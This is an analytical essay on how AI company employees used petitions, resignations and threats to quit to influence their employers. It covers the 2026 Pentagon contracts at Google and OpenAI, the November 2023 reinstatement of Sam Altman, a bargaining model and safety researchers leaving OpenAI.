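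On the same Thursday, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their own leaders to keep to the limits Anthropic had defended. Their argument was about bargaining as much as ethics. The Pentagon was negotiating with both companies, they wrote, and was trying to make each fear that the other would give in. A company that expects its rival to sign has a strong reason to sign first, because if it refuses alone it loses the business and perhaps the government's goodwill. Refusing would be much safer if every company knew that the others would refuse too.

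By Thursday evening, more than 160 people from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI had signed the letter, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*. By Saturday the totals were 573 and 93 (WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*), and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later reported almost a thousand signers. The organisers checked that signers worked at the two companies but let them stay anonymous.

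The plan had a gap, however, because the executives were the ones who needed reassurance. Employees at each company could learn from the letter what their counterparts thought, but the executives were negotiating in private and had made no promises to one another.

### OpenAI signs

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said publicly that week that his company shared Anthropic's limits. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted to enforce these limits by continuing to improve its monitoring during deployment, having researchers with security clearances track how the military used the models, and running the models only in the cloud, which would keep them out of devices such as drones.

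Altman was already negotiating his own deal when he made those statements. OpenAI announced it within hours of the collapse of Anthropic's talks, according to Hvylya's summary of an account in The Atlantic. The company said its contract protected the same two limits as Anthropic, but outside analysts found wide loopholes in the wording. By then nearly 100 OpenAI employees had signed in support of those limits, and some customers were boycotting ChatGPT.

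Altman apologised within days, admitting that the deal had looked "sloppy and opportunistic", and said that OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. The company then announced new wording under which the government would not intentionally use its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on hardware and robotics, resigned over the deal on 7 March. Fortune (2026) cited her resignation as evidence that OpenAI had lost at least one employee over the dispute. She was the most senior employee to protest at OpenAI, but she resigned after Altman had promised the changes, so her departure cannot have caused them.

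OpenAI partly changed course, keeping the contract but tightening its terms on surveillance. Staff pressure was one of several causes, alongside the boycott and harsh public criticism, and no internal record has emerged to show which mattered most. Employees had an advantage because Altman had publicly endorsed the limits only hours before he announced the deal. They could hold him to his own words, much as Google's staff had used the AI principles against Dragonfly. The new terms are nine months old, so it is too early to tell whether they will last.

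### Google signs

The most determined effort at Google to prevent a deal focused on Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project. Alex Turner, the DeepMind scientist, reasoned that management would not care much if 100 research engineers quit but could not do without Dean. Dean had also signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. The Decoder reported that more than 100 employees had written to Dean asking for the same limits as Anthropic's. Turner, who organised the petition, put the final number of signatories at about 250.

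Turner then wrote a 25-page proposal that Google could have offered the Pentagon. It would have required human control over each use of force and barred AI profiling of people not already under investigation. A panel of senior staff would have advised on contracts, and any decision to overrule it would have appeared in a yearly report to Google's AI employees. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, passed the proposal to two senior policy staff. Turner says they never gave him an assessment.

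Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, publicly breaking with his employer's silence. Turner believes Dean could have stopped the deal by threatening to leave, and infers from the final terms that Dean made no such threat. Turner acknowledges that this is a guess.

Some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven after protests, according to a March New York Times report that Turner quotes. The employees who signed the court brief reminded them of that episode, and some officials feared that Google would back out again. These concerns may have delayed an agreement, but in late April Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose".

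When news of the likely deal leaked, about 600 employees wrote to Sundar Pichai. They asked Google to reject all classified work, a broader demand than the one in "We Will Not Be Divided". Google's staff cannot easily check what a customer is doing on a classified network, so the signers saw no other way to guarantee that Gemini would not contribute to serious harm. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reported that more than 20 directors and vice-presidents had signed openly. By 4 May the letter had about 1,000 signatures, according to a DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan.

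Google replied in an internal memo that it "proudly" worked with the American military and would continue to. The memo did not explicitly mention the new agreement. The researcher told Nolan that many colleagues had not heard of the contract, or even of the letter, because Google had announced nothing internally. Turner learned about the signing shortly before midnight from a Signal group chat.

Turner resigned on 9 June. That month a Google director also quit over the military contracts, saying that management had lost its moral compass (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*). Dean left over the summer to start a company with three colleagues. Pichai had tried to keep them, and no public evidence connects Dean's departure to the Pentagon.

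In October the BBC reported on more Google employees who had resigned or were about to, and Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) reproduced much of its account. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher, left because he thought Google's oversight was too weak for military and classified settings. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, said the company's growing military work made her ashamed to work there. She stopped working the day after the deal became public, using sick leave and holiday, and formally resigned in October (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

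Google told the BBC that it reviewed all such contracts consistently and had safe channels through which employees could raise concerns. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reported that in early November Google told its British staff it would not enforce its nondisparagement clause against people who criticised the company after leaving. The staff who opposed the Pentagon contract won no visible change to it.

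The departures may have made the next contract easier to sign. One current DeepMind employee told the BBC that many people who had joined for the original mission could leave, and that early-career recruits could replace them. Another said that many who felt strongly had already left. This is the loss of critics that Hirschman described on the Nigerian railway, although two anonymous accounts are too little evidence to tell how widespread it is.

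Google did withdraw from one military project in 2026, a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. It pulled out on 11 February, after its entry had advanced. Bloomberg saw records showing that the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review, although Google's official reason was a lack of resources. The staff letters came two weeks later, so they played no part in the decision. The ethics reviewers could judge the drone project because its purpose was clear from the start, whereas an "any lawful purpose" contract gives them no particular use to judge.

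### How the two contracts differ

The best-known passage of Google's agreement with the Pentagon covers the two uses that Anthropic had excluded, domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. It states that Gemini is not intended for either and "should not be used for" them without proper human supervision. Experts told Nolan that this passage states an expectation and does not bind the Pentagon. Google also agreed that it has no right to veto lawful government decisions and that it will help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

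Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the legal research group LawAI, said the contract terms OpenAI had published seemed to include a real guarantee against certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance, while Google's agreement did not. He also saw no sign in OpenAI's terms that the company had to change its safety filters on request. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, called Google's agreement "strictly weaker" on the available evidence.

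Suppose an agency buys location records from a data broker and wants a model to identify everyone who attended a series of protests. Legal experts told Nolan that American law generally allows the government to buy such data and analyse it with AI. Google's terms would let the agency go ahead, and if Gemini refused the task, Google would have to help change the filter responsible. Under OpenAI's terms, the company could argue that the request broke the contract, but it is less certain that it would win. Bullock pointed out that OpenAI had released only a small part of its agreement, and that clauses elsewhere could undermine the guarantee.

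Neither company is known to have obtained a firm ban on autonomous weapons. The clearest gain from the protests of early 2026 is therefore OpenAI's wording on surveillance. Google accepted weaker wording when it signed two months later, although the objections to OpenAI's first version were common knowledge by then. Ó hÉigeartaigh was disappointed that Google's deal had attracted so much less debate. The DeepMind researcher suspected that management hoped people had moved on.

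### Signatures as a share of staff

The table divides the signatures on each letter by the number of people who could have signed it. Axios put the 2026 headcount at nearly 200,000 for Alphabet, Google's parent company, and fewer than 10,000 for OpenAI. The figure of 4,000 for DeepMind follows from TIME's statement that nearly 200 signers made up about 5% of its staff.

| Letter | Signatures | Headcount used | Share |
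|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | just over 4,000 | 80,000 | 5% |
| Google DeepMind, military customers, 2024 | nearly 200 | 4,000 | 5% |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", Google signers, 28 February 2026 | 573 | 200,000 | 0.3% |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", OpenAI signers, 28 February 2026 | 93 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Google, classified work, May 2026 | about 1,000 | 200,000 | 0.5% |

Between 2018 and 2026, the share of Google's staff who signed fell to a tenth, because the number of signatures fell to a quarter while the company grew to two and a half times its 2018 size. Even if as many people had signed in 2026 as in 2018, the share would have dropped to 2%.

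The protest of 2026 was much smaller relative to the company, and managers had less reason to fear general unrest. But employees had not necessarily come to accept military work, because other factors would also have lowered the number of signatures. The Maven petition took more than two months to pass 4,000 signatures, while the figure for 2026 dates from about a week after the deal. Many employees in 2026 did not know there was anything to sign, and Google had closed many of the mailing lists through which the earlier petition spread. Layoffs and the prospect of automation had also made people more cautious.

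The share of employees who signed also depends on which headcount is used, since most of Alphabet's 200,000 employees do not build AI models. The 250 people who signed the petition to Dean would be about 6% of DeepMind if they all worked there and it still had 4,000 employees, but some worked in another research division and DeepMind may have grown since 2024.

The share of staff who sign does not predict the result. Google gave up Maven when 5% of its staff had signed, but DeepMind's leaders conceded nothing when the same share signed in 2024. At OpenAI about 1% signed, and the company changed its contract. Counting signatures also gives a vice-president the same weight as a new recruit, although management would find the vice-president much harder to replace.

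### Who should decide

The Pentagon's main argument is that companies lack the authority to decide how the military uses AI. Sean Parnell, its chief spokesman, said that the military would use AI for all lawful purposes and would not let any company dictate its terms (Dallas Express). Voters can remove a government and Congress can forbid a weapon or a form of surveillance, but nobody elected the engineers at Google or the executives at Anthropic. A supplier that writes its own limits into a contract is in effect making defence policy. A commander who relies on a model also needs to know that its maker won't withdraw it when staff object.

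Anthropic accepts much of this. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and asked only for a narrow set of exceptions (DW). Hassabis has defended Google's position on related grounds, saying in an interview that the world had become much more dangerous, that nobody could take the success of democratic values for granted, and that AI companies therefore had to work with governments.

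The protesters reply that "lawful" offers less protection than it seems to. Congress wrote the surveillance laws before AI could combine scattered purchased data into a picture of a person's life, so a use can be legal simply because no legislator foresaw it. The government also largely judges its own conduct. Turner gave the example of American strikes on boats off Venezuela, which had killed more than 150 people. The Pentagon insisted they were legal, while independent legal experts thought some might be war crimes. He accepted that a government may look for another supplier if it dislikes a company's terms, but he objected to the threat to ruin a company for refusing.

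The second objection is that refusing achieves nothing if a rival takes the work. The evidence for it is strong. Within about two months of Anthropic's refusal, the Pentagon had agreements covering its classified networks with eight companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Refusing could even make matters worse if the rival takes fewer precautions.

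The stronger one of these two objections is, the weaker the other becomes. If rivals can easily do the work, a company that declines it has not overruled an elected government, which can simply hire someone else. The complaint that private companies are making public policy is much more serious when nobody else can do the work, because a refusal then changes what the military is able to do. In 2026 the first case was closer to the truth, so the objection from democracy was weaker than Parnell made it sound, and the objection that refusal is futile was stronger.

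Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms and that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, would have supplied a model anyway. He thinks that an early refusal by Google could still have led OpenAI and Anthropic to join it, and that a stand by several large companies would have made the rest of the industry less timid. That was also the hope behind "We Will Not Be Divided", but it went untested because OpenAI made its deal the next day.

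Turner also rejected the argument that concerned people should stay to influence decisions from inside. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he wrote that Hassabis was among the decision-makers throughout, yet Google's contract still contained no binding concession to the staff who had raised ethical concerns. Turner allowed that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, but outsiders cannot check that. He concluded that society should not depend on individual employees or executives standing firm, and called for independent auditors, binding contracts and eventually legislation.

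## What gives staff bargaining power

Alex Turner believed that Google could do without 100 research engineers but not without Jeff Dean. OpenAI's staff relied on numbers instead in November 2023, when nearly all of them threatened to leave together. The board had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on a Friday, and by the following Tuesday night it had agreed to take him back.

The threat worked faster than almost any petition. But the staff were defending their chief executive against the board that was meant to supervise him, so their success is much weaker evidence that employees can restrain the people who run AI companies.

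### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled its commercial arm and had a duty to put the safety of humanity ahead of the company's success, or even its survival. By the autumn of 2023, several directors no longer trusted Altman. At their request, Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a fellow director, helped compile about seventy pages of internal messages and personnel documents. Farrow and Marantz (2026) reviewed Sutskever's memos for *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*. The memos accused Altman of misleading executives and directors, including about safety procedures. Four directors voted to dismiss Altman: Sutskever; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, the head of Quora.

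On Thursday 16 November the four told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, their decision and asked her to become interim chief executive. At noon on Friday they dismissed Altman and said in a short statement that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, from the board, and he left the company hours later. Microsoft, which had pledged as much as $13 billion to OpenAI, heard the news 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did. By that night the head of research, Jakub Pachocki, and several other researchers had resigned too. Many more employees were promising Altman and Brockman that they would follow, according to emails and text messages from court filings that GeekWire examined.

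Microsoft's lawyers spent Saturday preparing a subsidiary that could employ Altman and his colleagues, and by evening they had the papers ready to file on Monday. Altman campaigned to return, with help from lawyers and publicists, and demanded that the directors who had moved against him resign. The staff also had money at stake. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Within hours of Altman's dismissal, the firm put the deal on hold and suggested that it would go ahead only if he came back.

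On Sunday the board refused to reinstate Altman and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. That night Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that the company would hire Altman, Brockman and colleagues who wanted to join them.

The staff letter circulated on Monday. It had more than 500 signatures by the morning, according to *The OpenAI saga is far from over* (Shontell, 2023), and 747 by the end of the day, according to *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (The Irish Times, 2023). That was 97% of OpenAI's 770 employees. The signatories demanded that the whole board resign and that Altman and Brockman return. Otherwise, they wrote, they might leave "imminently" for Microsoft, which had assured them all of jobs. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal. The remaining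 directors still held out and were prepared to find out whether staff would really leave.

By Tuesday the argument was about who would sit on a new board. Altman discussed candidates by text message with Nadella and other Microsoft executives, who rejected some of them even though Microsoft had no board seat and no formal say in the choice. Late that night OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive. Bret Taylor, a former Facebook executive, would chair a three-member board. The other members would be Lawrence Summers, a former president of Harvard, and D'Angelo, the only one of the four directors to keep a seat. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board. In a message to staff that OpenAI published, Altman said the company had not lost any employees. Pachocki and two other researchers who had resigned had already come back.

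Staff pressure was the main reason the board reversed Altman's dismissal. The board resisted Microsoft and the investors through Sunday, when it appointed Shear, but gave in within two days of the staff's letter. Investors could threaten to sue, but only the staff, by quitting, could leave OpenAI with nobody to run it. Sutskever testified in 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he changed sides because he feared the instability would destroy the company (Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026)). Altman was still chief executive in 2026, so the reversal also passes the two-year test.

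### Why the threat was credible

Most employees who threaten to resign must find another job and worry that their colleagues will stay behind. Microsoft removed both problems by offering to hire the whole team under the same leaders. Nadella later confirmed that the company had estimated the cost of matching their pay and unvested equity at roughly $25 billion, or about $32 million for each of the 770 people.

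OpenAI's staff also had possible employers besides Microsoft. Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, asked OpenAI's researchers for their CVs and offered to match their salaries, and an investor told The Irish Times that rivals were "crawling all over" the staff.

The share sale also strengthened the threat to leave. Equity normally discourages people from leaving, because they give up money when they go. But employees who stayed at OpenAI without Altman could no longer count on the sale, which Shontell judged almost certain to fall through unless he returned. Siding with the board therefore did little to protect their money, and they could recover the whole payout if they forced it to back down.

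Microsoft could also have put the team back to work quickly. It already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and supplied the computers OpenAI used to train its models. SemiAnalysis's *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team*, written during the crisis, estimated that the move might set the team back by only four to six months, even without access to OpenAI's intellectual property.

Some employees later said they had been bluffing. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) summarised a Business Insider report in which current and former staff said they had not wanted to work for Microsoft, which they thought slow and bureaucratic, and had feared losing money by moving. According to Wccftech's *OpenAI employees did not want to work for Microsoft*, which drew on the same report, some had felt pressure to sign. The 97% figure therefore overstates how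 many would have left.

A threat can be credible even if some of the people making it are bluffing. The directors could not tell which of the 747 signers meant it, but they did not need to believe all of them to conclude that the company might collapse. According to The American Bazaar, Nadella, who knew OpenAI well and had good reason to find out how serious the threat was, testified in 2026 that he had been very worried that employees would leave en masse.

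### Whose side the staff were on

OpenAI's board existed to overrule management if commercial success conflicted with safety. In his report, Sutskever accused Altman of creating an environment unsuited to developing advanced AI safely. When the directors acted on that report and other concerns, the staff joined Altman and the investors in defeating them. According to Shontell, one of the investment firms helped draft the staff letter. Fortune (2023) concluded that commercial interests had won and that OpenAI would move further from its safety-first roots.

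The signers had reasons other than money. The board had barely explained itself, and employees who knew Altman well had no way to judge an accusation that came without evidence. They also thought the dismissal was reckless. According to the letter reproduced in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, the directors had told OpenAI's leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That could have been true given the board's duties, but it was a poor way to persuade 770 people whose jobs depended on the company. An employee who cared about safety could reasonably have thought that OpenAI would be safer intact than after a rushed transfer to Microsoft.

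But the employees were threatening to cause that transfer themselves. If they had followed through, they would have continued their research in an ordinary company whose directors answered to shareholders. Microsoft's offer also depended on its own interests. Nadella said in his deposition that the worst outcome would have been for OpenAI's people to join a competitor. He had a large investment to protect and a chief executive he wanted back. Staff who wanted to delay a profitable product on safety grounds could not expect their company's largest investor to offer them all jobs.

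The new board was less independent of Altman than the old one. The departing directors had pressed for replacements who could oversee an independent investigation of the allegations, but Farrow and Marantz report that OpenAI chose Taylor and Summers after close conversations with Altman. The two men then supervised the law firm that reviewed the dismissal. In March 2024 the firm found that Altman's conduct had not required his removal, though OpenAI published no written report, and Altman rejoined the board.

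### A simple model of when a company gives way

The bargaining can be written as an inequality. It is an illustration and leaves out a good deal, but it separates things that people often lump together as "leverage". A company gives way when

N × C + R > V

where N is the number of people it expects to leave, C is the cost of losing each of them, R is the damage to its reputation, and V is what the decision is worth to it. N is the company's own estimate, so a petition with many signatures may barely raise it if managers think the signers will stay.

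Suppose a company has 1,000 employees and a contract worth $300 million in profit. Each departure costs it $2 million in recruitment and delay. If 50 employees sign a protest letter, the bad publicity costs $20 million, and if 950 sign, it costs $60 million. Managers expect 10% of the signers to leave if no other employer is waiting to hire them, and 60% if a rival has offered to hire everyone on the same pay.

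| Protest | Expected departures | Cost of departures | Reputational cost | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 signers, no employer waiting | 5 | $10 million | $20 million | $30 million | Company keeps the contract |
| 50 signers, employer waiting | 30 | $60 million | $20 million | $80 million | Company keeps the contract |
| 950 signers, no employer waiting | 95 | $190 million | $60 million | $250 million | Company keeps the contract |
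| 950 signers, employer waiting | 570 | $1,140 million | $60 million | $1,200 million | Company gives way |

With these numbers, even a near-unanimous protest fails until somebody offers the protesters jobs. But the company should give way once it expects 121 of the 950 signers, or about 13%, to leave, so a threat can succeed even when most signers are bluffing.

If each departure costs the company $2 million, the small protest would fail even if all 50 signers quit. But suppose the signers are the only people who understand a critical system, and losing each one would cost $10 million. With a rival ready to hire them, 30 would be expected to leave, at a cost of $300 million. Reputational damage would bring the total to $320 million, so the company should concede even though the signers are only 5% of its staff.

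In practice, the harm from departures does not simply add up. The hundredth departure from a team may hurt far more than the first, because nobody remains to cover the work. Managers may also refuse a demand they would otherwise meet, for fear of encouraging the next one, which in effect raises V. For OpenAI's directors, who were not trying to maximise profit, V was the value of having a chief executive they could trust, and they initially seemed willing to risk the company for it. Sutskever changed his vote when he came to think that the company might disappear.

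### How scarce the protesters are

Belfield analysed the AI community's bargaining position in early 2020, when Google had recently withdrawn from Maven and OpenAI was a much smaller laboratory. Belfield used a definition from labour economics, under which a side has bargaining power if it can make a failed negotiation harmful to its opponent while avoiding or withstanding the harm itself. Belfield then examined the conditions that labour economists expect to affect this power.

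Most of the factors that affect bargaining power favoured the staff. Technology companies' products needed constant maintenance, so managers could not easily wait out a dispute. Many companies sold to the public, which made them more vulnerable to bad publicity than a contractor such as Palantir. They could not run a research laboratory with only a few staff, and replacements were hard to find. Even specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. Employees had also shown that they were willing to act together, but few belonged to a union, and confidentiality agreements limited what they could say.

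Belfield expected two things to decide whether this power lasted. The first was the supply of trained people, which was growing as universities expanded their courses. This would weaken the staff's position unless demand grew as fast. Estimates of how many trained people already existed ranged from 22,400 to 300,000. The second was whether newcomers would share the outlook of a community whose members had attended the same small conferences for years. Belfield also warned that companies might need fewer highly skilled people if they moved from research towards putting finished methods into products.

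Demand clearly stayed high for the most sought-after researchers, but their enormous pay packages are weak evidence of an ordinary engineer's bargaining position. This gap matters for protest because C in the inequality is an average, which can hide very large differences between employees. A company may be able to ignore most of a petition's signers but not a few top researchers among them.

Belfield's appendix treated military AI in the United States as a game with three players (the government, company managers and employees), any of whom could block a change. That was a fair description while the Pentagon depended on a few reluctant companies, but it no longer fitted in 2026, when the Pentagon had several willing suppliers.

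### What researchers said they would do

When staff are united, more of them are likely to leave, and managers find it harder to dismiss the protesters as a fringe. Surveys from around the time of Belfield's paper give some idea of how much unity there was over military work, then the main cause of protest.

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 3,030 people contacted in September and October 2019, 524 (17%) completed at least part of the questionnaire. Among respondents, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 20% strongly opposed work on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. Google's decision not to renew its Maven contract was supported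 by 59% and opposed by 9%.

The researchers then asked those who opposed each kind of work what they would do if their own organisation took it on. Among opponents of autonomous weapons, 75% said they would avoid working on the project, 42% said they would resign or threaten to, and fewer than 1% said they would do nothing. Of all respondents, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out publicly.

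If a third of a laboratory's researchers left, few contracts would be worth the loss. But the survey question combined resigning with threatening to resign, which is much easier, and a brave answer carried no risk. During Google's Maven protest, about a dozen people resigned while some 4,000 signed the petition. The comparison is imperfect, since Maven's software analysed footage and did not choose targets autonomously, and most of Google's staff were not AI researchers. Still, managers would be right to discount survey answers. Respondents were also more likely than non-respondents to work in universities, and a professor has less reason to fear losing a job over a company's weapons contract.

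The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, found much less hostility among people in industry. *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports a survey of 160 AI professionals in the United States. Both phrases in the title come from respondents, who gave them as the best reasons for and against accepting Pentagon money. According to CSET, 39% were neutral about working with the military, 38% were positive and 24% were negative. CSET had sent the questionnaire to several thousand people, so only a few per cent replied, and they may not have been typical.

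The two results can be reconciled because the surveys asked about different kinds of work. Zhang and colleagues got their strongest reaction when they asked about machines that kill without human control, whereas CSET asked about Pentagon-funded projects in general, which include a great deal of logistics and office software. Aiken and colleagues also found more opposition to battlefield uses than to others. A later CSET note, *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*, compared two surveys and found in both that most technology professionals were comfortable working on Pentagon projects, though attitudes varied by use. Organisers can therefore expect far more support for opposing a particular weapon than for opposing military customers in general.

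These figures record opinion in the field in 2019 and 2020, before ChatGPT. The companies have since hired many people who did not take part in the early protests, so the figures cannot show how many employees would resign today.

### Executives and rivals

Executives who side with the staff can tell a board how many people really mean to leave, and their own departure would harm the company more than most. At OpenAI, almost the whole leadership took part. Murati signed the letter even though she had supplied material for Sutskever's memos and was the board's first choice to run the company. Sutskever's signature weakened the board's position even more, because he held one of its four votes. When Google's staff opposed the classified Pentagon contract in 2026, some directors and vice-presidents sided with them, but no top executive is known to have threatened to leave.

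Support from executives is valuable to protesting staff partly because it is rare. Executives usually made the decision that staff object to, or have to carry it out. OpenAI's leaders sided with employees when the board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, but there is little reason to expect the same unity when staff are protesting against the leaders themselves.

Rival companies can help a protest by competing for staff, which increases the number of employees expected to leave, as Microsoft and Salesforce did in 2023. They can also hurt it by competing for the contract, which makes the contract more costly to give up. If turning down the hypothetical $300 million contract would also give a rival a lasting place with the customer, the contract's value to the company might rise to $500 million. Losing the 50 specialists, at a cost of $320 million, would then no longer be enough to make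 the company turn it down.

Customers can also add to the pressure by leaving. In November 2023 Anthropic and Cohere, another model developer, received more enquiries from OpenAI customers seeking an alternative in case the crisis continued. The later boycott of ChatGPT over OpenAI's Pentagon contract fits Belfield's point that companies selling to the public have more to fear from a scandal. Staff have a harder time mobilising customers against a product that only governments buy.

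### Layoffs and automation

Layoffs make employees less willing to leave, since resigning is riskier when other companies are cutting jobs too. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, said in 2026 that cost-cutting across the industry had weakened employees and made it harder for them to organise. She told Fortune's reporter, Beatrice Nolan, that companies wanted to redirect money into AI and thought it might even replace engineers. She also thought staff were badly prepared because years of good treatment had given them little reason to organise. A current Google DeepMind researcher similarly said that automation was reducing headcounts across the industry, which made it harder to mount the kind of resistance that had ended Google's work on Maven. Both described what they had seen without giving figures, and had an interest in explaining why a campaign they supported was struggling.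 Their accounts show that some staff felt weaker in 2026, but not how much of the change came from automation and how much from layoffs, closed mailing lists or a shift in opinion.

In the inequality, automation mainly lowers the cost of losing an engineer whose work a model can do. If that cost fell from $2 million to $400,000, the near-unanimous protest by staff with another employer waiting would cost the company $288 million instead of $1.2 billion. That is less than the $300 million contract is worth, so the company would keep the contract. But the remaining staff could gain individual power. If a laboratory needs only 50 researchers to direct its AI systems, each may be harder to replace than any of its previous 1,000 employees. There would also be fewer people to disagree with management, and the company could more easily select people who were unlikely to.

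## Safety researchers leaving OpenAI, 2020 to 2024

In November 2023 OpenAI's board gave way to employees who were threatening to leave. Most of the researchers who quit over safety, before and after that crisis, left alone or in small groups and made no demand that the company could meet to keep them. Resignations like these put much less pressure on a company than a threat to leave. Managers may concede a lot to keep a researcher, but they gain little by conceding once the researcher has gone.

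When a safety researcher leaves OpenAI, the company loses a critic, and a rival or a new company may gain a skilled researcher. Outsiders sometimes learn something too, if the person leaving is willing and legally free to talk.

### The founding of Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020, and a group of colleagues left with him or within months. They founded Anthropic in 2021. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that Anthropic had seven founders, all former leaders at OpenAI.

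Amodei told Fortune in 2023 that the group had believed models would keep improving with more computing power, but that scale alone would not make them safe. In 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that arguing with someone else's vision was unproductive, and that it was better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own. In Hirschman's terms, he had given up on voice. He gave these explanations years later, as the head of a competitor. Nobody has traced any change in OpenAI's decisions at the time to the group's departure.

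Supporters of the move argue that a careful company among the leaders can push the others to copy its precautions. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that required stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous, and three months later OpenAI published its preparedness framework, based on a similar idea. Anthropic can claim only part of the credit. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that people at the company already had a plan in 2022 to seek voluntary commitments on how companies would respond when models crossed dangerous thresholds. A clearer case came in 2026, when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and employees at OpenAI and Google could ask their own leaders to keep to the same limits.

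Critics reply that another well-funded laboratory speeds up the race, because it buys chips, competes for researchers and releases models that its rivals feel they have to match. Anthropic held back an early version of Claude in 2022 and released Claude only in March 2023, after ChatGPT, so it did not start the commercial race. But it soon joined in, and by May 2026 it was preparing to sell shares to the public, as were OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI.

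Musk's exit from OpenAI had raised the same worry. When he told staff in February 2018 that he was leaving, Josh Achiam, a safety researcher, objected that Musk seemed to want to race towards advanced AI. Musk called him a jackass. Achiam testified in 2026 that Amodei later gave him a golden trophy with a message never to stop being "a jackass for safety". Musk founded xAI in 2023, when Amodei was already running his own competitor. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, agreed in court that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's, though she was giving a "speculative opinion". A founder who leaves over a laboratory's direction can therefore end up adding a less careful competitor.

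Anthropic's founding probably both gave the industry a company with stricter limits in some areas and gave OpenAI one more reason to hurry.

### The promised 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, a longtime safety researcher. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the processing capacity of the specialised chips used to train and run AI models, and researchers at a large laboratory compete for it.

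Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it never received anything close to that amount. It got a much smaller share in the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter. The team could ask for more between reviews, but executives routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati was among those involved in the decisions.

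The wording of the promise was ambiguous. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023 and therefore owed the team 20 units by July 2027. It could have supplied five units a year, or two a year for three years and 14 in the last. After ten months, OpenAI would have owed about four units under the first schedule and fewer than two under the second. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team which schedule applied, or even whether the promise meant 20% every year. The promise also covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so if the company's total had grown tenfold by 2027, the 20 units would have been 2% of it.

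In the spring of 2024, OpenAI could have argued that it still had three years to deliver the compute. That argument became much weaker in May, when OpenAI disbanded the team that was supposed to receive it.

Five sources said the team's access to compute got worse after the crisis of November 2023, while one said the team had struggled to get it from the start. Sutskever never returned to work after Sam Altman's reinstatement, although he remained an employee for another six months. The sources said he had been the only member of the team with enough standing to win arguments over compute. About 25 people were still on the team when it closed. The team had published experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas.

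### The departures of 2024

Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024. He told Vox he had gradually lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle artificial general intelligence (AGI) responsibly. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work.

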